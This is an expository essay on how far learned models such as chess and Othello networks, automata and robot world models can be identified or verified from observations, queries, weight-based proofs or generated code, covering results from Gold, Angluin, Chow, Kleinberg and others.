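The ten strings contain 32 letters. At each letter, the unrestricted grammar has four options, since it can print a or b and then either stop or continue. The even grammar has three, because it can't stop after an odd number of a's. If all options are equally likely, the sample has a probability of (1/4)³² under the unrestricted grammar and (1/3)³² under the even one, which favours the even grammar by a factor of about 10,000. The even grammar is longer to write down, and Horning's prior makes it 256 times less probable at the start, but after the ten strings it is roughly 40 times as probable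 as the unrestricted one.

Horning proved that, given enough data, this procedure makes the right grammar at least N times as probable as any grammar that assigns different probabilities to strings, for any number N. The chance of an exception shrinks towards zero as the data grows. Wrong priors only delay this result, as long as the right grammar's prior isn't zero. But Horning writes that with finite samples "we cannot prove that any particular grammar is correct".

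The proof also requires each string to be an independent draw from the same source, which Horning considers a strong condition. In 1988, Angluin showed that if the learner knows nothing about the probabilities, random draws let it identify only the classes it could already identify from Gold's texts, because a legal string may be so improbable that its absence is not evidence that it is illegal.

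The learner needs some idea of how long to wait for a string before rejecting a candidate language that contains it. *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* describes a method that works with probability one if the learner can calculate a minimum probability for each string under each candidate language. Suppose a string has a probability of at least one in 1,000 under one candidate. If the string is missing from 10,000 outputs, the learner can reject that candidate with little risk, because the chance of this happening if the candidate were correct is less than one in 20,000.

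This helps explain why random play can teach rules better than expert play. In a position with 30 legal moves, a random player chooses each with probability 1/30. If a move never appears in 300 visits to that position, it is almost certainly illegal, since a legal move would be missing only about four times in 100,000. An expert might avoid a legal blunder on all 300 visits. Most positions don't recur that often, so a learner has to pool evidence from similar ones, but a move's absence is still stronger evidence in random play. Next-token training uses absence too, because raising the probability of the tokens that occur lowers the probability of the rest.

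Training on random data gave better results in Othello and Manhattan, but the chess results are mixed. Balogh and Jelasity trained one ordinary network on 500,000 random games and another on 500,000 high-quality games. Against random play, the network trained on random games failed in 95.4 percent of games and the other in 82.3 percent. When White played the network's own choices, the network trained on random games failed less often, in 41.9 percent of games compared with 51.3 percent. Random games may be better evidence of what is legal, but they lead to a much wider range of positions, so a network may need more of them.

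### Rare rules and error-free tests

Even with random data, a sample can miss a rare rule altogether. If a rule shows itself in one game in 10,000, the probability that it doesn't appear in 20,000 independent games is

(1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ e⁻² ≈ 0.135

The observer therefore has a 13.5 percent chance of never seeing it, even though the sample is twice as large as the average wait. The risk of missing at least one rule is much greater when a game has several such rules. The last column below assumes ten equally rare rules that appear independently.

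| Games observed | Chance of missing one rule | Chance of missing at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 99.0% |
| 20,000 | 13.5% | 76.6% |
| 50,000 | 0.67% | 6.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.0045% | 0.045% |

These figures suit rules that permit something, such as an unusual capture, because a single example shows that the move is legal. No legal transcript can contain such an example for a prohibition. The only evidence of the ban on castling after the king has moved and returned is that players never castle in positions where it would otherwise be possible.

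That takes far more data. Suppose such a position occurs in one game in 10,000, and a random player would castle there one time in 30 if the rules allowed it. Castling would then occur in about one game in 300,000. An observer would need to watch about 900,000 games to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once if it were legal. If the players would never want to castle in those positions, no number of games would show whether the rules allow it.

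The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude from a run without errors. Let p be the probability that a model makes an error on one test. The probability of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest error rate that is still compatible with the result at the 95 percent confidence level:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This gives the 0.3 percent bound for the chess network that made no illegal move in 1,000 ordinary positions. After a million tests without an error, the bound would be about three in a million, and no finite number of tests would bring it to zero.

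As in chess, the bound holds only for the distribution the tests were drawn from. Suppose a model always fails in a kind of position that makes up one in 100,000 of the test positions. It has a 90 percent chance of passing 10,000 tests, and if it passes, the tester would report an error rate of at most 0.03 percent. If the model then faces opponents who reach that kind of position one time in ten, its error rate will be at least 10 percent, more than 300 times the reported bound.

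Most tests of a learned model require knowing the right answer, which is a further problem for someone who can only watch. The observer can check whether the model allows each new string the machine prints. If it allows n new strings in a row, it probably forbids less than 3/n of the machine's output. This is evidence of completeness but not of soundness, since a model that allows everything would also pass. Counting the illegal strings the model allows requires knowing the rules or having a way to try those strings on the machine.

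### Valid output without knowing the rules

Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied an easier task, in which the learner doesn't have to identify the language. After each string on the list, it outputs a string of its own. It succeeds if, from some point on, every output belongs to the true language and has not yet appeared on the list. They prove that one algorithm can do this for any countable collection of infinite languages, even when an adversary chooses the order of the strings. The infinite languages of finite automata form such a collection, so a learner can eventually generate only new, valid strings for a machine whose rules it can't identify.

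One of their examples uses numbers instead of strings. The hidden language is a set of evenly spaced whole numbers that either starts at some number and continues upward forever or extends forever in both directions. No learner can always identify the set, because an adversary can keep revealing lower numbers. But once 7 and 10 have appeared, the learner can safely continue with 13, 16 and 19, because any such set containing 7 and 10 must also contain those numbers.

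Some lists of languages offer no string that is safe under every remaining candidate. The general algorithm therefore works through the candidates L₁, L₂, L₃, … as follows:

1. After t strings, take the first t candidates and discard any that the data contradict.
2. Call a remaining candidate *critical* if every remaining candidate before it contains all of its strings.
3. Find the last critical candidate and output a string from it that has not appeared.

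Suppose the true language is L₈. The algorithm eventually discards each earlier candidate that lacks some string of L₈, because that string appears in the text. From then on, L₈ is always critical, and any critical candidate after it contains only strings from L₈. The last critical candidate is therefore either L₈ or a subset of it, so every output is valid, and the algorithm doesn't have to identify L₈ as the true language.

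The generator also cannot detect when its outputs have become reliable. The result shows that a sound generator is possible in the limit, but it doesn't provide a way to check an existing one. For a finite list of candidates, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove a stronger guarantee. After seeing a fixed number of distinct strings, which depends only on the list, a generator can produce valid new strings forever. In the opening example, a learner that considers only the even and unrestricted machines can safely print strings with an even number of a's from the start, since both machines allow them.

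This certainty holds only if the true machine is on the list. It also covers only strings that the learner chooses, whereas a chess network must find a legal reply to whatever its opponent plays. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their main result to a version of this harder task, in which an adversary supplies the beginning of a string and the learner must complete it.

### The cost in breadth

To keep its output valid, the algorithm may generate from smaller and smaller parts of the true language as it moves to later critical candidates. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked whether a generator could avoid this. They require the generator to become both sound and complete as random training data accumulate, so that it can output every unseen string of the language and no invalid ones. They prove that, for most collections of languages,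 a large class of generators can't achieve this, including those based on next-token prediction. With labelled examples of invalid strings, it becomes possible for every countable collection.

A generator can still cover a fair share of the language. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei measure that share by *density* in *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025). They list the strings of the true language in a fixed order and measure the fraction of the first n strings that the generator covers as n grows. Among the positive whole numbers, for example, the even numbers have density 1/2 and the powers of two have density zero. Earlier algorithms could end up with density zero, but Kleinberg and Wei found one whose density is always positive and whose outputs are still valid in the limit. But a positive density doesn't show which strings are missing, and they could include every string that uses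 some rare rule.

Two papers study generators that are allowed to make mistakes. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) requires the generator to cover strings promptly, not just eventually. Under this requirement, strong impossibility results again apply to generators that produce only valid strings, but allowing a small amount of invalid output makes breadth possible. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that the amount of invalid output needed for a given breadth depends on the collection of languages. For every density and every rate of invalid output, some collection allows exactly that combination and nothing stricter. For some collections, tolerating more invalid output doesn't increase breadth.

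These results mean that a developer can't promise both soundness and completeness just because they gave a training method enough valid examples. Like Gold's theorem, the results concern whole collections of languages, so they don't rule out a particular chess network that allows every legal move and no illegal ones.

### No free lunch

Every positive result so far depends on an assumption, such as a list of candidates, a limit on the number of states or a known kind of random source. The *no-free-lunch theorem* shows that some assumption is unavoidable. David Wolpert published its best-known version for learning in 1996. Suppose an unknown function assigns 0 or 1 to each of a finite number of inputs, and we average over all such functions with equal weight. Every learner then has an average accuracy of 50 percent on inputs outside its training data.

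The proof pairs each function that fits the training data and assigns 1 to a new input with a function that assigns 0 to that input but is otherwise identical. Both functions fit the data equally well. Whatever the learner predicts for the new input is correct for exactly one function in each pair. A sophisticated learner therefore does no better on average than one that flips a coin or one that reverses every pattern it finds.

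The usual reply is that the world isn't drawn uniformly from all possible functions. There are about a million (2²⁰) 20-letter strings of a's and b's, so there are about 2 to the power of a million ways to divide them into legal and illegal. Automata with at most 20 states can produce no more than about 2¹⁹³ of these divisions. Nearly all the rest can't be described more briefly than by listing the strings. The uniform average therefore gives almost no weight to the kinds of rules found in games, street plans or physics, and a learner that favours such rules can do far better than chance in a world that contains them.

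This reply convincingly explains why learning often works. It is less useful for verification, because an observer would have to know that the assumption holds for the machine being watched. Experience with other machines is some evidence that it does, but relying on that experience raises David Hume's problem of whether the past can justify beliefs about the future.

The sealed machine could, for example, follow the even rule for the first 1,000 letters of a string and then allow anything. It would need more than 1,000 states to count the letters, so a limit of 20 states would exclude it. But if all the strings so far are shorter than 1,000 letters, this machine and one that always follows the even rule could have printed them with the same probabilities. The observer may reasonably prefer the simpler machine, but the strings provide no evidence for the limit.

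## A finite machine that can be questioned or taken apart

Suppose the observer can now type strings into the sealed machine and see whether it accepts them. Testing the string "a" is enough to decide between the two candidate rules, because the unrestricted rule allows it and the even rule doesn't. But the machine that follows the even rule for 1,000 letters and then allows anything would also reject "a".

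Edward Moore proved in 1956 that for any finite experiment on a machine, a different machine could have given exactly the same responses. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) give a short argument for this in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test has N inputs, a machine with enough extra states to count to N can behave as expected for N inputs and differently afterwards. No finite experiment can therefore identify a machine that may have any number of states.

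### A lock with a billion codes

Moore also described machines that work like combination locks. Suppose a lock has eight buttons and opens on one sequence of ten presses. After every ten presses, it either opens or stays shut, then resets. There are 8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824 possible codes, and each failed attempt rules out only one. In the worst case, the tester has to try them all, which would take 34 years at one attempt per second.

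Yet the lock needs only 20 states. Ten record how many presses have been correct so far, from zero to nine. Another nine keep count after a mistake, and the last is the open state. A machine can therefore be very small and still very hard to test from outside.

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) proved a general version of this. If the unknown set contains just one of the 2ⁿ binary strings of length n, a learner who asks about one string at a time may need 2ⁿ − 1 questions. Three binary digits can represent each of the eight buttons, so the lock is the case n = 30.

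An error could be just as hard to find in a chess network that made an illegal move after only one particular sequence of moves. Balogh and Jelasity's oracle could search faster because it had access to the probability of each illegal reply, but the lock provides no similar information to guide a search.

### Tests that are conclusive if the number of states is limited

A known limit on the number of states changes the situation. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, independently showed that a finite set of tests is then conclusive. Suppose the tester has a proposed automaton with n states, none of them redundant, and the machine has at most m states, where m is at least n. The tests are built from three parts:

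1. A set of strings, P, that together reach every state of the proposed automaton and try every letter from each one.
2. Every possible sequence of up to m − n further letters, including no letters at all.
3. A set of endings, W, that together distinguish every pair of states in the proposed automaton by their responses.

Each test joins one string from each part. If the machine responds to every test as the proposed automaton does, the two are equivalent on strings of any length.

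For the even machine, P can consist of the empty string, a, b, aa and ab. One state accepts and the other rejects, so W needs only the empty string. If the machine has at most two states, those five strings are enough to identify it. It accepts the empty string and rejects a, so it has exactly two states. Its responses to b, aa and ab then show where the other three transitions lead.

If the machine may have three states, the letter b might lead to a third state that also accepts. The tester then has to try one more letter after each string in P. With k extra states, the number of different strings is 3 × 2^(k+1) − 1:

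| Most states the machine may have | Strings to test |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 11 |
| 10 | 1,535 |
| 20 | 1,572,863 |
| 1,002 | about 6 × 10³⁰¹ |

Chow proved that m − n extra letters are enough by counting groups of states. If the machine passes, the endings in W sort its states into at least n groups. If some group still contains two states that behave differently, making the tests one letter longer splits at least one group. After m − n extra letters, either there are m groups, one for each possible state, or all the states within each group behave the same.

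If the machine is known to have at most 20 states, about 1.6 million tests are therefore enough to confirm the even rule. The same limit would make a test of the lock conclusive, but the tester would still have to try every code, because each possible code corresponds to a different 20-state lock.

Chow tried the method by hand on three software designs. A graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs needed about 400 tests, which revealed eight errors. A process control system with five states and four inputs needed 48 tests, which revealed a subtle error that simpler tests could have missed. The third design, for telephone switching, needed 135 tests after Chow reduced it to 11 states and five inputs, but the checking was never finished.

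In all three cases Chow assumed that the correct version had no more states than the design, and he calls the limit a matter of human judgement. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) also notes that the limit is hard to estimate in practice. Vaandrager and Melse point out that adding one yes-or-no variable to a program can double its number of states.

They propose limiting how deeply the extra states are hidden instead, by assuming that every state lies within k letters of one that a known string reaches. They prove that Chow's tests are also conclusive under this assumption. With k = 18, the 1,572,863 strings in the table therefore cover machines with up to 786,431 states, as long as every state is within 18 letters of one reached by the empty string or *a*. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) extends similar guarantees to other types of automata.

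The new assumption is easier to believe, but the tests still can't confirm it. The machine that changes its rule after 1,000 letters violates the assumption but would pass every test. For a trained network, neither limit has an obvious small value. Nothing in the design of Othello-GPT, for example, forces similar positions to share a state.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Chow's method checks an automaton that someone has already proposed. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, constructs one from a teacher's answers to two kinds of question. The first, a *membership query*, is whether the machine accepts a particular string. The second, an *equivalence query*, is whether a proposed automaton matches the machine exactly. If it doesn't, the teacher must supply a *counterexample*, a string that one accepts and the other rejects.

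The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* explain a version of the algorithm with a four-state counting machine. A three-state machine works the same way. Suppose it accepts a string exactly when the number of b's leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The learner knows only the alphabet, a and b.

1. The learner asks about the empty string, a and b. The machine rejects all three, so the learner proposes an automaton with one state that rejects everything.
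2. The teacher rejects this proposal and gives the counterexample bb, which the machine accepts.
3. The proposal treats b as leading back to the start. But adding another b gives an accepted string after b and a rejected one after the empty string. The start and b must therefore be different states, and the ending b distinguishes them.
4. The learner records in a table how the machine responds to each known state, and to each state followed by one more letter, both with and without the ending b. The row for bb matches neither known state, so bb becomes a third state.
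5. Every other row now matches one of the three states, so the learner can propose a complete automaton.

The finished table, called an observation table, looks like this:

| String | Accepted? | Accepted with b added? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No | No | 0 |
| b | No | Yes | 1 |
| bb | Yes | No | 2 |
| a | No | No | 0 |
| ba | No | Yes | 1 |
| bba | Yes | No | 2 |
| bbb | No | No | 0 |

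The last four rows show which state each added letter leads to. Adding an a never changes the state, and adding a b to state 2 leads back to state 0. The teacher confirms that this automaton is exactly right. The learner has asked about 11 different strings and made two proposals.

For a machine with m states and an alphabet of s letters, the algorithm needs at most m equivalence queries. It also needs at most m²(1 + s) membership queries to fill the table, plus a few to analyse each counterexample. The lock has 20 states and eight buttons, so filling its table takes at most 3,600 membership queries.

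The learner avoids the billion attempts that the lock required earlier because it can make equivalence queries. When it proposes that the lock never opens, the teacher has to reply with a sequence that opens it, so the teacher must have done the search or already known the code.

### Who can confirm that an automaton is exactly right

Someone who has a game's published rules as an automaton can compare them with the proposal by a standard procedure. If a machine has a known limit on its number of states, Chow's tests can determine whether the proposal matches it. If the machine is unfamiliar and has no known limit, Moore's result means that nobody can be certain of a match from outside.

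Angluin's 1988 paper acknowledges that even a human expert may be unable to answer equivalence queries correctly. It suggests replacing them with random tests. The learner draws strings from some distribution, asks how the machine classifies each one, and accepts the proposal if it agrees on all of them. Let ε be the largest error rate the learner will tolerate and δ the acceptable risk of ending with a worse automaton. The number of tests for the i-th proposal is

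qᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2), rounded up

A proposal with an error rate above ε passes qᵢ independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^qᵢ, which is less than δ/2ⁱ. These probabilities add up to at most δ, however many proposals the learner makes. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first proposal needs 369 random tests, the second 439 and the tenth 993.

The guarantee is now only that the automaton is probably right on at least 99 percent of strings from the chosen distribution, not that it is exactly right. This guarantee has the same limits as the 3/n bound for a run of error-free tests.

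A learner who proposes that the lock never opens and tries 369 random codes will almost certainly accept the proposal. The new standard counts this as a success because the proposal is wrong about only one code in a billion, even though that code opens the lock and is the only interesting fact about it. Making ε small enough to rule out this proposal would take about four billion random tests, nearly four times as many as trying each code once.

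### Turning a network into an automaton

The teacher can also be a neural network. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applied L* to recurrent networks that had learned to accept or reject strings. Membership queries were easy to answer by running the network on the given string, but equivalence queries were harder because there is no standard procedure for comparing a network with an automaton.

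Their solution used the list of numbers that a recurrent network updates after each letter. The researchers divided the space of possible lists into regions and treated each region as a single state, which gave them a second automaton that roughly summarized the network. They compared this summary with the proposal from L*, and whenever the two disagreed about a string, they ran the network on it. If the proposal was wrong, they gave L* the string as a counterexample. If the summary was wrong, they split one of its regions and continued.

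Every counterexample found this way is a real disagreement between the network and the proposed automaton. But the method can't guarantee that the final automaton is equivalent to the network, because the proposed automaton and the summary may match each other while both differ from the network. In one experiment, the method stopped too early and accepted a two-state automaton that described the network badly.

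The method worked well on networks that learned simple rules. Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata, and in 36 cases the method recovered the exact automaton that produced the training data. In most of the others it ran out of time, though the automata it had built by then were often very accurate.

The method also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, was right on all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted 25.net, 2hs.net and 5x.nem, none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexamples in 400 seconds.

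Another network had learned to check whether parentheses balance, and it classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. The new method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Random sampling again missed the error, and the automaton it produced followed the rule only up to two levels of nesting, compared with eight for the new method.

Weiss and colleagues write that such errors were "annoyingly frequent" in networks with perfect scores on large test sets. When a network has learned something messy, L* keeps adding states to account for the irregularities. For the email network, L* reached 134 states before running out of time, and the resulting automaton did little better than chance on the training strings. A failed extraction can therefore be a warning sign, but it doesn't give a readable description of what the network learned.

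The researchers could recognise 25.net as an error only because they knew what an email address looks like. The method also depends on the network's running summary, which ordinary transformers don't keep. L* can still use membership queries on a transformer, but the equivalence check would need a different design.

### Proofs from the weights

Someone with access to a network's parameters can also try to prove something about its behaviour on every input. A transformer has a fixed context length, the largest number of tokens it can receive at once, so it has finitely many possible inputs, and a tester could in principle run them all. Othello-GPT makes its last prediction after 59 moves, each represented by one of 60 tokens, which gives about 10¹⁰⁵ sequences, and even the legal ones are far too many to check.

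*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied networks small enough for this kind of check. Its 151 transformers were each trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer and one attention head, without the separate neurons found in Othello-GPT. Running all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs showed that the networks were right 99.92 percent of the time on average. Four numbers was the longest input for which this was feasible, since five would give 64⁵ = 1,073,741,824 inputs, as many as the lock has codes.

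The researchers then looked for shorter proofs, based on how the networks work. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's weight by about 3.4, so a 50 gets more than 200,000 times the weight of a 40.

Every proof has two parts. One is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network with this design. The other is the result of running that calculation on a particular network's weights. If the explanation behind the calculation is wrong, the proof is still valid, but the accuracy it guarantees may be very low.

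One proof reduces the work by checking only inputs that contain at most three different numbers. For the input 12, 31, 50, 20, it checks simpler inputs that end in 20 and have 50 as their largest number, with either 12 or 31 as the only other number. It shows that if the network is right on all of these, it must be right on the original too. Shorter proofs combine more cases and assume the worst about anything they leave out.

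| Method | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also combine cases with small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention calculation | 4 million | 67.5% |

The second method takes about four million times less work than running every input and still gives a strong guarantee. But it leaves about 787,000 inputs unproved, while an average network gets only about 13,000 wrong. The proof can't show which of the unproved inputs the network gets wrong. Even a proof of 99.9 percent accuracy would fall short of soundness.

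Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees because they left small effects unexplained. The network's weights contain irregularities that look like noise. These usually cancel out in practice, but a proof that doesn't explain why has to allow for the possibility that they all increase the error. In one attempt, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. This would be a serious obstacle for a network as large as Othello-GPT.

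*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to judge explanations of networks. An explanation is better if it leads to a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee. Several explanations can fit the same network, but this is less of a problem here because a valid guarantee holds whichever explanation suggested it. The paper also cites later work on such proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

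These proofs also need an exact statement of the right answer, so they can't check a network against rules that nobody knows.

### Game rules written as code

Another approach is to produce a readable model from the start. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Murphy and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a game's rules in ordinary language, along with records of play, and had it write a Python program that runs the game. A planning algorithm then uses the program to look ahead and choose moves.

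Such a program makes its world model explicit. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions the program must provide. One returns the state that follows a move. Another returns all the legal moves in a given state, which directly gives N(s), the set of moves the model allows. A tester doesn't need a probe to find the board or a probability cut-off to decide which moves count as allowed.

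A tester who has the rulebook can read the program line by line or compare it with a trusted program. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a computer can compare the two programs in every one. Chess has far too many positions for that, but a person can still check whether the castling code requires that the king has not moved. Finding the same condition among the 86 million parameters of a chess network would be much harder.

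Readable code can still be wrong. Lehrach and colleagues say that their planner avoids illegal moves only if the generated program is correct. The usual check is to replay random games and see whether the program predicts each new state. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) concluded that passing this check doesn't guarantee that a program is good enough to play with. Random games can fail to trigger a rare rule that a planner then encounters while looking for a win.

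The same paper distinguishes what the language model was told from what it could infer. This is hard with a familiar game, because a language model that writes correct code for chess may be recalling the rules from its training text. So the researchers also used a small game, after checking that the model couldn't recall how its pieces move.

If the language model receives only records of play, its program is a guess from finite evidence, like any other learned model. Suppose it writes two programs, one that forbids castling after the king has moved and returned to its starting square, and one that allows it. Both may reproduce every recorded game. A reader can see exactly where the programs differ, which is harder to do with two networks. To find out which is right without a rulebook, someone would have to set up that position and try to castle.

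## Cameras and robots: hidden variables with no known rulebook

To check whether a chess program allows castling, a tester can at least set up the exact position. A robot has only camera images and other sensor readings. It isn't given the speed of an approaching car as a number, and no rulebook lists the effects of its actions.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe this situation with two equations:

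s′ = f(s, a)

x = g(s)

Here, s is the hidden state, a is an action, s′ is the next state and x is what the sensors record. A learned model has an encoder h, which turns recent observations and actions into a list of numbers z, and learned dynamics f̂, which predict the next list from z and a. The training data contain only x and a, so the learner has to infer both the state and the rules.

### Different variables, same predictions

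Suppose a cart moves along a track. Its state is its position p and velocity v, and a push a changes the velocity. In suitable units, the true rules are

p′ = p + v

v′ = v + a

Now suppose a model stores c = p − v and d = p + v instead. Its rules are then

c′ = ½c + ½d − a

d′ = −½c + 1½d + a

If the cart is at position 2 with velocity 1, a push of 1 takes it to position 3 with velocity 2. The model starts from c = 1 and d = 3 and predicts c′ = 1 and d′ = 5. Half the sum of the predicted values is 3, the cart's new position, and half their difference is 2, its new velocity.

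The new variables turn the axes by 45 degrees and stretch them. Any other invertible change of variables T works too, as long as the rules change to match:

f̂(z, a) = T(f(T⁻¹(z), a))

No experiment can distinguish these models, because they predict the same observations after every sequence of actions. We can ask at most for *identifiability*, meaning that unlimited data of a given kind would single out one model, up to differences that don't matter.

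A change of units or axes does no harm if the model only has to predict, but it matters to someone who wants to use one variable at a time. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one learned variable mixes the positions of both objects, a correction meant for the cup can also shift the knife.

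Other differences are errors. A model that stored only p would represent a moving cart and a stationary one at the same position as the same state, and no change of variables could recover the velocity.

Observations alone don't determine the hidden variables. Independent component analysis tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as the voices of several speakers from several microphones. In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that this is generally impossible if the mixing can be any nonlinear function. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about networks meant to separate, without labels, the factors behind images.

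*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) describes how to construct the rival variables. The method first transforms the true variables into independent ones with standard Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. It then rotates these, which leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and undoes the first transformation. The new variables have the same distribution as the true ones and fit the observations equally well, but each may mix several true variables.

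### Actions that the data leave out

The relabelled carts agree about every action. Passive recordings can also leave open models that disagree about actions nobody took. Suppose a car's log covers a driver who brakes at every red light and at no other time. Let r be 1 when the light is red and b be 1 when the driver brakes, so r and b are always equal in the log. If braking slows the car by 10 km/h each second, the formula

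change in speed = −kb − (10 − k)r

fits the log perfectly for every number k. With k = 10, the brakes slow the car. With k = 0, red lights do, and a planner using that model would expect the car to stop at a red light without braking. More recordings of the same driver would not help, but braking once at a green light would.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, separate recovering the state from recovering the effect of actions. In their setting, the hidden state z follows

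z′ = Az + Ba + noise

The matrices A and B give the effects of the current state and the action. The states, actions and noise are Gaussian, the process's statistics don't change over time, and each observation contains the whole state. A network learns to predict its own encoding of the next observation. Its encodings must also have a standard Gaussian distribution, which stops it from encoding every observation as the same point.

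The first condition is about how predictable the hidden state is. Each independent direction in the state is scored by the share of its variation that the previous state and action predict, and the lowest score must be greater than the square of the highest. Scores of 0.9 and 0.85 meet this condition because 0.9² = 0.81, but scores of 0.9 and 0.5 do not. In the second case, a curved function of the value along the first direction may be more predictable than the value along the second, and the network could encode that function instead of the second direction.

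The second condition is that actions still vary in every direction when the state is fixed. The driver's log does not meet this condition. If both conditions hold, every network with the lowest possible prediction error has recovered the state up to a rotation or reflection, as well as the average effect of every action.

Barely meeting the second condition is risky. Zhang and colleagues prove that if actions mostly follow from the state but include random deviations of size σ, a model's error can be 1/σ² times as large on freely varied actions as on the usual ones. With σ = 0.1, the error can be 100 times as large.

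The simulations used four different ways of turning states into observations. When the state completely determined the action, the networks predicted the results of the usual actions accurately but those of other actions badly. Adding random variation to the actions improved the predictions for other actions and the plans based on them. With enough variation, the planner's average distance from its goal fell almost to zero.

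In a separate test of the first condition, errors shrank smoothly as the gap between the scores widened, with no jump at the theoretical limit. Meeting the condition is enough for recovery, but recovery does not suddenly fail without it.

In practice, the most informative deviations may be dangerous. Few people would let a test car ignore red lights at random to find out what its brakes do. Hidden conditions that alter the dynamics, such as the friction of a floor, can also change between recordings. *Meta-iLaD* (2026) treats these conditions as a third thing to identify, alongside the state and the dynamics.

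### Assumptions that make recovery possible

The result on actions extends *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026). A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the encoding of one observation from the encoding of a related one, without predicting pixels. LeJEPA, a simple version, pulls the encodings of related observations together while keeping the distribution of all encodings Gaussian.

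Suppose the hidden variables are independent and Gaussian, and each has a correlation of ρ with its own value in the next video frame. Any encoding of them splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, w₃, … that add up to 1. Its correlation from one frame to the next is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

If ρ is 0.9, a purely linear encoding has a correlation of 0.9, a quadratic one 0.81 and a cubic one about 0.73. Training for the highest correlation therefore favours a linear encoding, and the Gaussian requirement limits it to rotations and reflections of the true variables. A planner can choose the same actions with any of these, provided that rotating the state doesn't change the planner's objective.

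Klindt and colleagues prove that, among worlds with independent variables, stable statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee linear recovery. The theorem doesn't cover a variable such as whether a door is open or closed.

Even in a Gaussian world, the cup and the knife may stay mixed, because rotating the variables doesn't change their distribution. Zheng and colleagues separate them using each variable's *footprint*, the set of pixels or other measurements that it affects. Suppose the cup's position affects ten pixels and the knife's affects ten others, for a total of 20 links between variables and pixels. After a 45-degree rotation, each mixed variable affects all 20 pixels, so there are 40 links. Their method chooses the rotation with the fewest links.

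They prove that choosing the model with the fewest links identifies every variable, up to order and sign, if no two variables have the same footprint, a condition called *structural diversity*. The proof also requires that the variables' effects on a measurement don't cancel exactly. Footprints can overlap, so a lamp that brightens the whole image isn't a problem. But if two variables affect exactly the same pixels, the method can recover them only as a pair, not individually. The researchers have tested the method on simulated and rendered scenes but not on a physical robot.

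Zhang, Chen and Chen instead rely on a preference for simple functions. They treat each hidden variable as +1 or −1 and measure a function's complexity by the largest number of variables it multiplies together. For a single task, computing the answer directly is never more complex than first recovering the hidden variables. With many tasks, sharing one set of variables can remove more complexity than it adds.

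Which variables the network then learns depends on the tasks. If all possible tasks are equally likely, every encoding that keeps the information is equally complex on average, much as all learners are equally accurate on average under the no-free-lunch theorem. If simpler tasks are even slightly more common, then as the number of tasks grows without limit, the least complex solution recovers each true variable, though the variables' order and signs may differ.

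The functions that are simple for the network to represent must also be the kind that describe the world. In an experiment with thrown and colliding objects, replacing some of a transformer's standard nonlinear functions with linear or quadratic ones improved its predictions for speeds and sizes outside the training data. This supports the theory, although quadratic functions are especially well suited to objects that follow parabolas.

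### What recordings can test

An engineer with sensor logs and no rulebook can check some of these assumptions, though none of them completely.

| Assumption | What the recordings can reveal | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Actions vary when the state is fixed | Different actions after nearly identical observations | Whether something the sensors missed prompted the difference |
| The statistics are stable | Changes between earlier and later recordings | Whether they will change in future |
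| Observations contain the whole state | Different results after the same observation and action, which may mean that something is missing | Whether the cause is missing information or chance |
| Footprints are distinct | Several rotations with equally few links | Whether the encoding was a rotation of the true variables to begin with |
| The hidden variables are Gaussian | Very little | Almost everything, because training makes the encodings Gaussian |
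| Simple tasks are more common | How complex the tasks look in the learned variables | How complex they are in the true ones |

The Gaussian assumption is especially hard to test. The first step in constructing rival variables can give even non-Gaussian variables a Gaussian distribution, so a Gaussian encoding is not evidence that the world's hidden variables are Gaussian.

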